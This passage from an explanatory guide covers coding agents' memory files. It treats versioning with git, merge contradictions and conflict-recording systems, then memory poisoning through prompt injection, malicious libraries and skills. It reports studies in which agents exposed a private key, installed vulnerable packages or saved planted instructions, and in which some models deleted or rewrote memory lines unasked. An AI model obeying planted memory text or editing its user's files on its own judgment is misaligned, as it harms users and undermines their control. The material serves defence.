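`git blame` then shows the agent's name, and the commit message records where the rule came from. Some tools instead credit the agent in the commit message, which `git blame` doesn't display. Git doesn't verify names in either case, so this record is only as reliable as the program that makes it. It is also accurate only if each commit contains one author's changes. If Ruth corrects a line while the agent is adding others, and the agent then commits the whole file, git credits her correction to the agent. Committing before an agent starts and again when it finishes prevents most of these errors.

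A commit that mixes code with memory is also hard to undo selectively. If the agent fixes a payment bug and adds a wrong note in the same commit, reverting that commit to remove the note would also bring back the bug.

Claude Code's notes are outside the project folder, so the project's history doesn't include them. When Ruth changed "21 January" to "12 January" in MEMORY.md, git recorded nothing. She can turn the notes folder into a repository of its own:

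```
cd ~/.claude/projects/<project>/memory
git init
git add -A
git commit -m "Notes before today's session"
```

Someone still has to commit regularly, because git can't recover a version that existed only between two commits. Like a session transcript, the history also keeps text that Ruth later deletes from the file, such as a customer's phone number.

### Memory systems built on git

Letta builds committing into its product and gives each agent its own git repository, separate from the project's. According to Letta's current documentation, an edit becomes part of the agent's memory everywhere only after someone commits it and pushes it to Letta's server, so a person who corrects a file by hand has to do both. As of June 2026, the harness reminded the agent when it had left changes uncommitted. Users could also back up and restore the memory, but Letta warned that restoring overwrites the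 current state, including any corrections made since the backup.

Git also lets several of Letta's agents write at once. Each background agent works in its own worktree and merges its changes back when it finishes. In Letta's example, several agents learn from a user's old Claude Code and Codex sessions, each reading a different part of the history. The announcement gives reasons for this design but no benchmark results.

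*Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related system for a single agent working on long tasks. The agent keeps plain-text files in a folder called `.GCC`. One file contains the overall plan, and each branch (a separate line of work) has a log of every step and a file of summaries. The agent calls COMMIT to summarise a finished piece of work, BRANCH to try another approach, MERGE to combine the results and CONTEXT to look up earlier work. Each new summary builds on a rewrite of the previous one, so information may gradually be lost, but the log keeps the original steps.

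The researchers added these features in stages and had Claude 4 Sonnet attempt 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-Bench Verified at each stage:

| What the agent had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No structured memory | 67.2% |
| The plan and COMMIT | 69.1% |
| Also the logs and CONTEXT | 75.3% |
| Also a file describing the project | 77.8% |
| Also BRANCH and MERGE | 80.2% |

The largest gain came from the logs and the command for reading them, which fits the earlier evidence for keeping original text. Branching and merging added 12 solved tasks out of 500, a gain small enough to be chance. The full system made 111 tool calls per task, compared with 48 for an agent that kept its whole history. Wu and colleagues cite the cost of another benchmark to argue that extra effort doesn't explain the improvement, but they never gave the other agents the same number of calls. No person edited the files during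 the experiments.

Guo (2026), in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, proposes tying memory to the code's own history. When a developer commits code, Guo's tool, Rekal, saves the agent sessions that produced it and links them to the commit. Git then takes over four jobs that other memory systems have to build for themselves:

- The commit shows which session led to which change.
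- A program can rebuild the search index from the saved sessions, so the index needn't go out of date.
- A session becomes available to the rest of the team only after its code has merged into the main branch.
- Code review controls what leaves the project.

Rekal also labels the moments when a person interrupted to correct the agent. In Guo's example, an engineer tells the agent not to retry failed messages after a fixed delay, because all the retries would arrive at once. A colleague who later asks about the delay can see that a person made the decision, which `git blame` would not show.

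The third job is less of a safeguard than it seems. Reviewers approve the code, so a session that falsely explains working code can still get through. Rekal also stores sessions in a database file, so git can keep versions of the file but can't show a readable diff between them.

On one project, a model acting as a blind judge scored the context Rekal assembled for 15 real developer questions at 0.83 out of 1, with a 95% range of 0.67 to 0.97. On a second project, the score was 0.47. Guo describes such results as directional because the samples are small. The scores measure how well Rekal finds and combines old sessions. Testing git's contribution would require comparing Rekal with the same sessions stored outside git.

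### A merge that contradicts itself

Suppose the pool project has a shared notes file called payments.md:

```
# Prices
- A lane costs 900 pence an hour
- Store prices in pence

# Receipts
- Send receipts by email
```

The price goes up, so Ruth changes 900 to 950. Meanwhile the agent is working on receipts in its own copy of the repository. It reads the old price and adds a line at the bottom. Git merges the two versions and reports no conflict:

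```
# Prices
- A lane costs 950 pence an hour
- Store prices in pence

# Receipts
- Send receipts by email
- Print "£9.00 an hour" on each receipt
```

The next agent to work on receipts may now print the wrong price. Neither writer made a mistake, since the agent's line was correct for the version it had read.

Git compares both new versions with the last one they had in common. If *b* is a passage in that common version, *r* is Ruth's version of it and *a* is the agent's, the merged passage *m* is

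$$m = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } a = b \text{ or } a = r \\ a & \text{if } r = b \\ \text{conflict} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only Ruth changed the price and only the agent changed the receipts, so git keeps both changes. Git compares only the text, so it doesn't check whether the prices agree.

It also reports conflicts where none exist. If Ruth and the agent each add a harmless note at the end of the same list, git can't tell which should come first, and it leaves both between markers for someone to sort out:

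```
<<<<<<< HEAD
- Ask for a phone number with every booking
=======
- Offer a waiting list when all lanes are full
>>>>>>> agent-notes
```

The agent may be the one that resolves the conflict. Letta's instructions tell it how to resolve a conflict between its own copy and the server's, and their example replaces the whole file with new text. An agent that followed the example could drop Ruth's line without realising that a person had written it.

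### Merging by section or with a model

The *agent-memory* tool can replace git's merge rule for the tool's own files. Each section has an identifier in a comment, and the tool combines two versions by matching these identifiers, so two people can add separate sections in the same place without causing a conflict. Each developer has to install this feature in their own copy of the repository.

Merging by section wouldn't catch the wrong price, because Ruth changed one section and the agent changed another. A tool that asked for review whenever two writers had edited the same section would catch more contradictions than git if related facts were kept together. It would also interrupt people more often over unrelated edits.

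A model can compare meanings, and Git Context Controller uses one for MERGE. Whether merged memory makes answers more accurate is still an open question. The *GitOfThoughts* researchers had got merging between agents to work, but had yet to compare its accuracy with that of simply joining the two memories end to end. The danger is that the model settles a disagreement it should have reported. *MEMOIR* (2026), a system that merges related memories, tells its model to keep both sides of a conflict, with any dates and conditions, and not to choose a winner. The merged text replaces the originals only if it passes three tests:

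- At least 60% of the votes from a panel of model judges are that nothing has been lost.
- At least 45% of the originals' significant words survive.
- The new text is no more than 90% as long as the originals together.

The word test allows more than half of those words to be missing, and the new price could be one of them. The judges therefore have to catch most serious omissions.

### Recording a conflict instead of settling it

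Some systems store each fact as a separate record, so a program can notice when two values disagree. What it should do next depends on why they disagree. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three cases, all of which have come up at the pool:

| Kind of conflict | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A newer fact replaces an older one | The lane price rises to 950 pence | Use the new value and mark the old one as past |
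| A person corrects an error | The closure is on 12 January, not 21 January | Stop using the wrong value |
| Both are true in different circumstances | Members book eight days ahead, everyone else seven | Keep both, with their conditions |

The survey advises against treating all three with a single rule that the newest entry wins.

*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) keeps every claim and produces a conflict record when two active claims give different values for the same property. If one agent records a deadline of 25 March and another records 26 March, the next agent sees both dates and can choose one, ask or decline to answer. Its choice doesn't alter the stored claims.

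On 282 questions with conflicting evidence, StateFuse answered 97.5% correctly, the same as a memory that kept only the latest value. The benchmark usually counts the latest value as correct, so detecting a conflict doesn't raise the score. StateFuse showed the contradiction every time, while the simpler memory never did. When the researchers set StateFuse to abstain from close calls, its accuracy fell to 64.9%. By my arithmetic, abstaining lost 92 correct answers and prevented one wrong one.

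In a separate test of 50 artificial tasks, agents could check uncertain facts before acting. Those that kept all the conflicting values and abstained when the choice was close completed every task. Those that kept all the values but always chose one completed 80%, and those that stored only one value completed 60%. In the tasks they failed, agents in these last two groups acted confidently on wrong information. Recording conflicts therefore seems most useful when the agent abstains when it is unsure and a person or tool can find out which value is right.

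StateFuse can also save a correction as a lasting record. If Ruth withdraws the claim that a lane costs 900 pence, the program suppresses any copy of that claim, including one that arrives later from an old session. This would prevent a background process from restoring a mistake she had removed. Withdrawing a claim by its meaning worked in all 13 test cases, while withdrawing it by its exact identifier worked in ten. This permanence would be inconvenient if the pool went back to charging 900 pence.

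*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has the program decide which claim to trust. Each record is marked as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. Ordinary code looks for mechanical conflicts, such as two bookings of the same resource at the same time, and a model judges the rest. The losing claim stays in the memory with its new status, so a person can see what the system rejected.

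| Test | LatticeMind | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 75 questions with conflicting sources | 97% | 63%, one agent reading every source |
| Invented software projects with many outdated notes | 83% | 70%, a summary updated after each session |
| Two histories from the real Codex project | 51% | 61%, a summary written in one pass |

The first result is strong for such a small test. In a smaller run, removing either the code checks or the model's judgement lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 points. The last row matters more for coding agents. On real project history, a plain summary did better than LatticeMind, apparently because LatticeMind's fixed categories missed details the summary kept.

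For software projects, LatticeMind scores each claim by its type of evidence and adds 40 points if the claim has a commit behind it:

$$s = w + 40g$$

Here *w* is 60 for a code change and 12 for a note by a person, and *g* is 1 with a commit and 0 without. Ruth's note about the new price would score 52 at most. If the code still charged 900 pence, the committed code would score 100, so LatticeMind would treat 900 as current and mark her note as contested. This is sensible for a memory of what the program does now, but it gives the wrong answer to someone asking what the pool has decided to charge.

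*Memanto* (2026) checks for contradictions before saving and has the agent choose whether to replace the old entry, keep it, or store both and flag them for a person. A person sees the conflict only if the agent chooses the third option. *MELD* (2026) deals with memories on several machines. After a network failure, its copies came back into agreement in 30 of 30 trials, compared with 11 of 30 when the latest write replaced earlier ones. This result measures whether the copies match, and matching copies can still contain the same error.

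### Transactions and recovery

A database transaction is a group of changes that the program saves together or not at all. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agent memory and adds checks on what the agent tries to save.

The agent has to quote a source for each new value, and every word of the value must appear in the quotation in the same order. In a test, this rule accepted all 60 genuine values and rejected all 179 altered ones. The best of the other methods accepted 49 altered values. The researchers made the alterations by inserting negations, changing the order of words and substituting words from outside the source, which are the errors the rule is designed to catch. The rule doesn't check whether the source is true, and it would reject a correct paraphrase.

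When two saved values conflict, MemTxn shows the model only the newer one. Across five models, this scored 17 to 24 points higher than ordinary vector search on overlap with the correct answer. But the benchmark defines the latest statement as correct. In one example, the film director Cédric Klapisch is listed first as a citizen of France and later of Malaysia, and the expected answer is Malaysia. If the newer value always wins, a wrong line the agent writes in the afternoon would override the correct one Ruth wrote in the morning.

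MemTxn's recovery feature is easier to recommend. One change to a memory can affect several records, and a crash may leave only some of them updated. MemTxn saves a list of the current entries before the change and restores it if something goes wrong. In the hardest setting, it recovered fully in all 272 runs. A simpler method that undid only one entry failed in all 136 runs with the two most complicated kinds of fault. The experiments didn't include two writers working at once, so they don't show that MemTxn would protect Ruth's edits from an agent's.

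Git offers something similar for files. If the agent crashes after updating MEMORY.md but before updating prices.md, Ruth can run `git restore .` to return both to their last committed versions. That command also discards any uncommitted edits of her own.

### How much structure to add

The systems that record conflicts need a program to turn sentences into facts with a subject, a property and a value, and this step is often the weakest. Zhou and colleagues trained a model for each part of the job. The models for comparing claims and updating the memory got perfect scores on their tests, but the one for extracting claims scored only 0.30 out of 1. To detect the contradiction in payments.md, a program would have to recognise that "£9.00 an hour" on a receipt and "950 pence an hour" under Prices describe the same charge.

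Structured records are also harder for people to edit than plain files. Ruth can change a line in a Markdown file and save it. LatticeMind can produce a readable document from its records, but a person who edits that document changes only a copy, and the system would need a way to turn the edit back into a record.

For a team of two, better habits would probably help more than a conflict database. Ruth and Daniel can keep their rules in AGENTS.md, block the agent from editing it, and let the agent write freely in a notes folder with its own git history. They can also avoid writing the same fact twice. If the agent's line had been "Print the hourly lane price on each receipt", Ruth's change to the price would have been enough. After a merge, someone should read in full any short file that both sides changed, because the diff may not show an older line that a new one contradicts.

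Conflict records make more sense when many agents write to one memory and nobody can read every change. Even then, a lane's price belongs in the booking system's settings, where the website and receipts can use the same number.

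## How outsiders can plant text in memory files

An agent treats its memory files as guidance from its user, whoever wrote them. Someone who gets a line into AGENTS.md or MEMORY.md can therefore influence the agent in later sessions without talking to it. Experiments from 2026 show that agents often follow such lines and sometimes write them into memory themselves after reading an email or a document. The defences with the best results separate what an agent may remember from what it may act on, but researchers have tested them only as prototypes.

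### How the text gets in

Any program that runs under Ruth's account can change her memory files. Researchers at Cisco demonstrated this with a malicious code library for Claude Code users. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports that the library altered MEMORY.md files and one of Claude Code's hooks, and that the changes affected every project and survived restarts. Anthropic blocked this method in Claude Code version 2.1.50. The security company Snyk has also documented malicious skills that changed the memory files of people who installed them.

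People also bring in harmful text themselves. Developers share instruction files in public repositories, and anyone who copies one into a project adopts every line. Daniel could also merge a stranger's proposed change to AGENTS.md without reading it closely.

An outsider can get text into a memory file by misleading the agent with something it reads. In prompt injection, someone places text in a model's input to make it act against its user's wishes. The text is often in a web page, email or document that the agent opens for an unrelated task. The model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, and it can't always distinguish the user's instructions from the rest.

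*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways in which such text gets from a document into memory. The text may ask the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys. It may make no request but look like the kind of useful information that the harness has told the agent to save. If the text is in the context window during compaction, the agent may include it in a lasting summary. Finally, an agent that turns finished tasks into skills may include a step that an outsider supplied. In the last three cases the agent chooses the words, so the result looks like any other note.

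An instruction that the agent meets in passing has to work in that session. A stored instruction gets another chance whenever the file loads. If the agent follows it with probability *p* in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* sessions is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A 10% chance per session adds up to an 88% chance of it happening at least once over 20 sessions. The outsider doesn't have to do anything after the first day, and the original web page may no longer exist.

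### When the harmful line is already there

Gadgil and colleagues studied what agents do once a harmful instruction is in their files. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three instructions: add code that exposes the user's private login key, install an outdated package with known security flaws, or recommend one brand of credit card. They then gave the agent an ordinary task, such as writing a search algorithm or advising on everyday spending. They tested Claude Code with two Claude models and Codex with two GPT models, running ten trials of each combination.

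In a separate test, the researchers ran three sessions in a row and checked whether the planted instruction was still in memory at the end. The last column gives the average for the three instructions.

| Model | Exposed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card | Instruction still there after three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 96.7% |
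| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73.3% |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate, and a model that refused all ten times could still obey up to 28% of the time, by the 95% Wilson interval. The columns also can't show which goal is the most dangerous, because each instruction was in a different file. The file with the instruction about the key loaded automatically, but the agent had to open the other two files.

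Still, the models differed widely, and the stronger model wasn't always safer. GPT-5.5 recommended the card in every trial, and GPT-5.2 in four out of ten. A score of 0% didn't always mean that a model was cautious. GPT-5.2 accepted the instruction about the package but scored 0% because it left the user to carry it out.

A planted line can also do damage that remains after someone deletes the line. In the three-session test, Haiku exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of last ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to code that Haiku wrote in the first session, then found in the project later and treated as normal. Removing only the line in CLAUDE.md would have left that code in place.

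### What an agent should do with a suspicious line

Opus usually refused to follow the instructions about the key and the card but left them in place. When it noticed the card rule, it told the user which lines looked suspicious and offered to delete them. Other models edited the files without asking. Haiku deleted the card rule in four of ten sequences. GPT-5.2 removed the instruction about the key every time, and GPT-5.5 did so in eight of ten cases. Both GPT models replaced it with a security rule of their own. GPT-5.2 also moved the instruction about the unsafe package into AGENTS.md, which loads automatically, apparently because it mistook the instruction for a legitimate requirement.

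The workspace probably encouraged these edits, because one of its files included instructions for the agent to maintain its own memory and not ask permission for routine updates. Models might be less likely to delete lines in a project without such a rule.

Leaving the planted line in the file is risky because the next session may use a different model. Gadgil and colleagues give the example of a user who switches to a weaker model after nearly using up a token allowance. Haiku could then follow an instruction that Opus refused earlier that day.

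But an agent that deletes whatever it finds suspicious will sometimes delete what its user wants, such as a note about a preferred brand of credit card, which may be real. An outsider could also plant text that makes a real safety rule look malicious, so that the agent deletes it. If the agent writes a replacement rule in its own words, the user also ends up with a line that nobody asked for.

The agent should probably refuse the instruction, name the file and line prominently in its reply, and offer a diff that deletes the line. The harness could withhold the line from later sessions and subagents until the user decides. If the agent is running unattended, it makes sense to move the line to a file that never loads and leave a message, provided version history can restore the original. Gadgil and colleagues didn't test any of these arrangements.

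### How often outside text reaches memory

Gadgil and colleagues also report that outside content rarely got an agent to change its own memory files. This is their least certain finding. It comes from preliminary attempts that they say "do not trivially succeed", and the paper gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate. Studies that did measure the rate found that outside text often got into memory.

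| Study | Agent and model | Where the outside text was | How often the agent stored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgil and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude; Codex with GPT | Not described | Rarely; no figure |
| Dash and colleagues, June 2026 | OpenClaw and Hermes with GPT-OSS-120B | Documents, web pages, emails and tool results | 34% and 67% |
| Huang and colleagues, September 2026 | Claude Code and OpenClaw with DeepSeek and Qwen models | Text, PDFs and images supplied by the user | 67% and 74% |
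| Ma and colleagues | OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Emails, chat, a forum and a marketplace | 63% to 100%, depending on the task |

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, hid an instruction in material that accompanied a quiz question, then checked whether the agent had saved it. They ran Claude Code with models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so the results don't describe Claude models. Claude Code stored the instruction in 91.4% of cases when the material was plain text, 61.9% when it was a PDF and 47.5% when it was an image. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text goes straight into the task, whereas the agent has to open a PDF or image with a tool and is more likely to treat the contents as untrusted. Pasting a web page into the conversation may therefore be riskier than asking the agent to open it.

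Once the instruction was in memory, later sessions on Claude Code followed it 81.7% of the time, compared with 55.5% on OpenClaw. In one test on Claude Code, the success rate fell from 96.7% to 93.3% after the agent completed five harmless tasks. In another, it fell from 86.7% to 50%.

The choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement, since *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported high rates with a Claude model. Its outside text resembled routine updates, such as a new place to send messages, and the agent was already looking for information worth keeping. An agent may well refuse an obviously harmful command but still save a plausible change of procedure. Without details of what Gadgil and colleagues tried, nobody can tell whether their attempts were easier to recognise or whether Claude Code and Codex were better at resisting them.

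The harness's rules for saving notes also affect how easily outsiders can plant text. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, with the same model. Hermes, which saves information more freely, stored false but plausible facts in 64.5% of cases, compared with 8.3% for OpenClaw. An agent that remembers more of what it reads is more useful over a long project, but it also gives outsiders more opportunities to plant text.

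### Filters and reminders

Filters scan incoming text for prompt injection and block what they detect before the agent can save it. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 67.7% of the attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84.4% of the more obvious attempts but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting the filters to memory attacks slightly improved some of them but made the best one slightly worse.

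False facts are harder to filter out than hidden instructions. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added plainly worded false statements to a database memory until they made up 1.2% of its contents. Accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. The system's filter had caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in another test, but it blocked none of the 360 false statements. To detect a note that wrongly lists a pool lane at 900 pence instead of 950, a filter would need the correct price to compare it with. This problem isn't specific to databases, so a filter for Markdown notes would have it too.

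A reminder in the prompt is a simpler defense. Huang and colleagues told the agent not to save rules from outside sources, or disclose information because of a stored rule, unless the user confirmed it. For PDFs on Claude Code, the share of instructions that reached memory fell from 83.3% to 6.7%, but for plain text it fell only from 96.7% to 84.4%. The reminder did almost nothing to stop instructions already in memory, which still worked 96.7% of the time on both agents. This is a good reason to clean existing notes before relying on a new rule about what the agent may save.

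### Provenance that survives rewriting

Provenance could help when nothing in a note's text shows that it was planted, since a harness can record that the note came from a web page without judging whether it is true. But the record is easy to lose. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a malicious page and saves the contents in its own words. Weeks later, the note looks like the agent's own conclusion, and the agent acts on it. An agent can also lose track of the origin when a trusted tool repeats outside text, or when several planted copies seem to confirm one another.

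Louck's solution is to label each note when the agent writes it, based on how the information arrived and never on what it contains. A note made from several sources gets the label of the least trusted one:

$$\ell(\text{note}) = \min\big(\ell(x_1), \ldots, \ell(x_k)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the level of trust and $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the sources. To make a payment or send data based on an outside note, the agent needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources or fresh approval from the user. In Louck's benchmark of eight models, no attack succeeded against this system, while attacks that disguised their origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences. The result depends on correct labels. The method also restricts actions rather than answers, so the agent could still tell Ruth the wrong price.

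Using provenance only to rank search results works less well. Karunanidhi's system subtracts a penalty *p* from the score of an outside record and gives similarity to the question a weight *w*. An outside record *u* still ranks above a trusted record *t* if its lead in similarity is large enough:

$$s_u - s_t > \frac{p}{w}$$

With the default settings the threshold was 0.175, but the planted statements had gained about 0.32 in similarity because they resembled the questions, so the penalty made no measurable difference. A larger penalty raised the threshold to about 0.54 and brought accuracy back up from 31.7% to 70% in a test where most outside records were harmless. But when the correct answers came from outside, the system excluded all of them, and accuracy fell to 4.2%.

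An ordinary Markdown line has no such label. Someone could add one as text, but an agent could drop or change it when rewriting the line, so the harness should store the label elsewhere. OpenClaw does something similar when it skips loading a MEMORY.md file because its own records mark the contents as untrusted.

### Separate trust zones

ZoneClaw, a modified version of OpenClaw, divides memory by how far the agent may rely on it.

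| Zone | Files | Who can change it | Can it guide actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | AGENTS.md | The user | Yes |
| Trusted | MEMORY.md and TOOLS.md | The user and the gatekeeper | Yes |
| Untrusted | OBSERVATIONS.md | The observer | No |

The observer process reads outside content and records claims with their sources, but can't send messages or take other outward actions. The gatekeeper compares those claims with the policy and the trusted notes, and is the only process that can promote a claim to MEMORY.md. Two other processes plan and carry out the user's tasks without seeing OBSERVATIONS.md.

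In 480 trials with four models, attacks succeeded 372 times without a defence and six times with ZoneClaw. The agent still completed the user's task in 458 trials. With Sonnet 4.6, the planted claim remained in the untrusted file in 119 of 120 trials but never affected a later action. In a separate test, the gatekeeper promoted all the harmless facts in each of 30 trials, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything.

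Ma and colleagues also tested the system without the gatekeeper, so that every observation went straight into trusted memory, and attacks succeeded in 34 of 60 trials. Separate files therefore do little good if the agent copies everything from one to the other.

These are the strongest results for a defence that uses ordinary Markdown files, but the prototype separates the processes with instructions and checks in the harness instead of operating-system permissions. Attackers who knew the design failed in all 30 trials, which is too few to rule out a better attack. The gatekeeper might also promote a false fact that contradicts nothing in trusted memory, such as a wrong lane price. But if it can't confirm a claim, the processes doing the work never see it, so the claim is of little use to the agent.

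### Restricted writing and review

A narrower defence is to stop the agent from changing the most important files. If Ruth blocks writes to AGENTS.md with Claude Code's `deny` rule and sandbox, a misled agent can't add instructions there. Ruth could still copy in a bad file herself, and a program outside the sandbox could still change AGENTS.md. Blocking writes to MEMORY.md as well would stop the agent from saving notes there.

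Having a model review each change before the agent saves it has reduced successful attacks modestly. In *ZoneClaw*'s tests with Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded in 97 of 120 trials without a defence and 82 of 120 with an automatic reviewer. Ma and colleagues adapted the reviewer from another project, so the reviewer's original developers might have got better results.

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, found even less benefit. SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with extra security, checks its memory and can restore an earlier snapshot. Across five models, these features reduced the success rate of memory attacks by only about one percentage point. Restoring a snapshot can undo an attack only after a person or program notices that something is wrong.

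Gadgil and colleagues recommend that a person review every change to high-impact files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. None of these studies measured how often people catch a planted line in a diff. Review is still worthwhile for a shared instruction file, because it changes rarely and one bad line affects the whole team.

### Passwords and keys in plain text

Memory files can also expose information. Developers sometimes put an API key in an instruction file so that the agent can run the project. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a paid service or reach private data, and anyone who can read the file can use it.

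Radware's *The New .env* reports a scan of about 100,000 instruction files on public GitHub. The security company found about 100 real credentials for outside services and about 300 weaker ones, such as passwords for test databases. Sixty percent of the keys it could safely test still worked. The scan covered files such as GEMINI.md and AGENT.md but not CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.

| File | Files scanned | With a serious credential | With any real credential |
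|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI.md | 29,609 | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| AGENT.md | 14,289 | 0.17% | 0.69% |

These rates are low, but they cover only public files. They are also minimum estimates, according to Radware, which sells a product for detecting such leaks. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key did not appear in the project's other documentation, so developers seem to treat instruction files as more private than they are.

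People probably typed most of these keys. Only 10% to 16% of the commits that added them showed signs of AI authorship, though some tools leave none. Agents can save keys too, and Radware found some in sections where Gemini had recorded its memories. The settings files that connect agents to outside tools can also contain secrets. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid.

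A key in a memory file also enters the context window whenever the file loads, so it may reach the model's provider and the session transcript. A prompt injection could then make the agent reveal it. Ruth should keep the key in a password manager or in the settings of the program that needs it, and put only the key's name in AGENTS.md. If she has already published a key, she has to cancel it and create a new one, because deleting it from the file leaves it in the git history and in other people's copies.

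### Whether readability helps

A person can find a planted instruction in a plain-text file without special software, but only by reading the file. Most of the developers interviewed for *MemoSync* rarely read their instruction files in full. Even someone who does may miss the instruction, because a harmful line can look like a normal convention and some characters are invisible in an editor.

The agent could tell the user when to check the memory file. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested whether agents do this. Three combinations of agent and model received instruction files that presented removing safety checks from code as good engineering. Across 36 tasks, the share of secure solutions changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. The agents attempted each task only once under each condition, so this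 is weak evidence that the files were harmless.

Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, named the instruction file in about two-thirds of its final messages. In one case it explained that it had left out checks because CLAUDE.md asked it to, and warned that bad input could still cause an error. That would give a reviewer a good reason to open the file. OpenCode, running a Qwen or DeepSeek model, mentioned the file mostly in its reasoning, which users are less likely to read. In 18 sessions it called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in only four of the final messages. Recognising the attack also didn't reliably protect the code.

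It is more realistic to ask people to read changes than whole files. If Ruth and Daniel keep their instruction files in git, this command shows everything that anyone has committed to them in the past week:

```
git log -p --since="1 week ago" -- AGENTS.md CLAUDE.md
```

Most weeks the output will be empty or a few lines long. Ruth can use the same command for MEMORY.md if her notes folder is under git. For each new line, she should ask who wanted it and where the information came from. If the lane price has changed to 900 pence and neither she nor Daniel knows why, they should check with the pool before the agent uses the new price.
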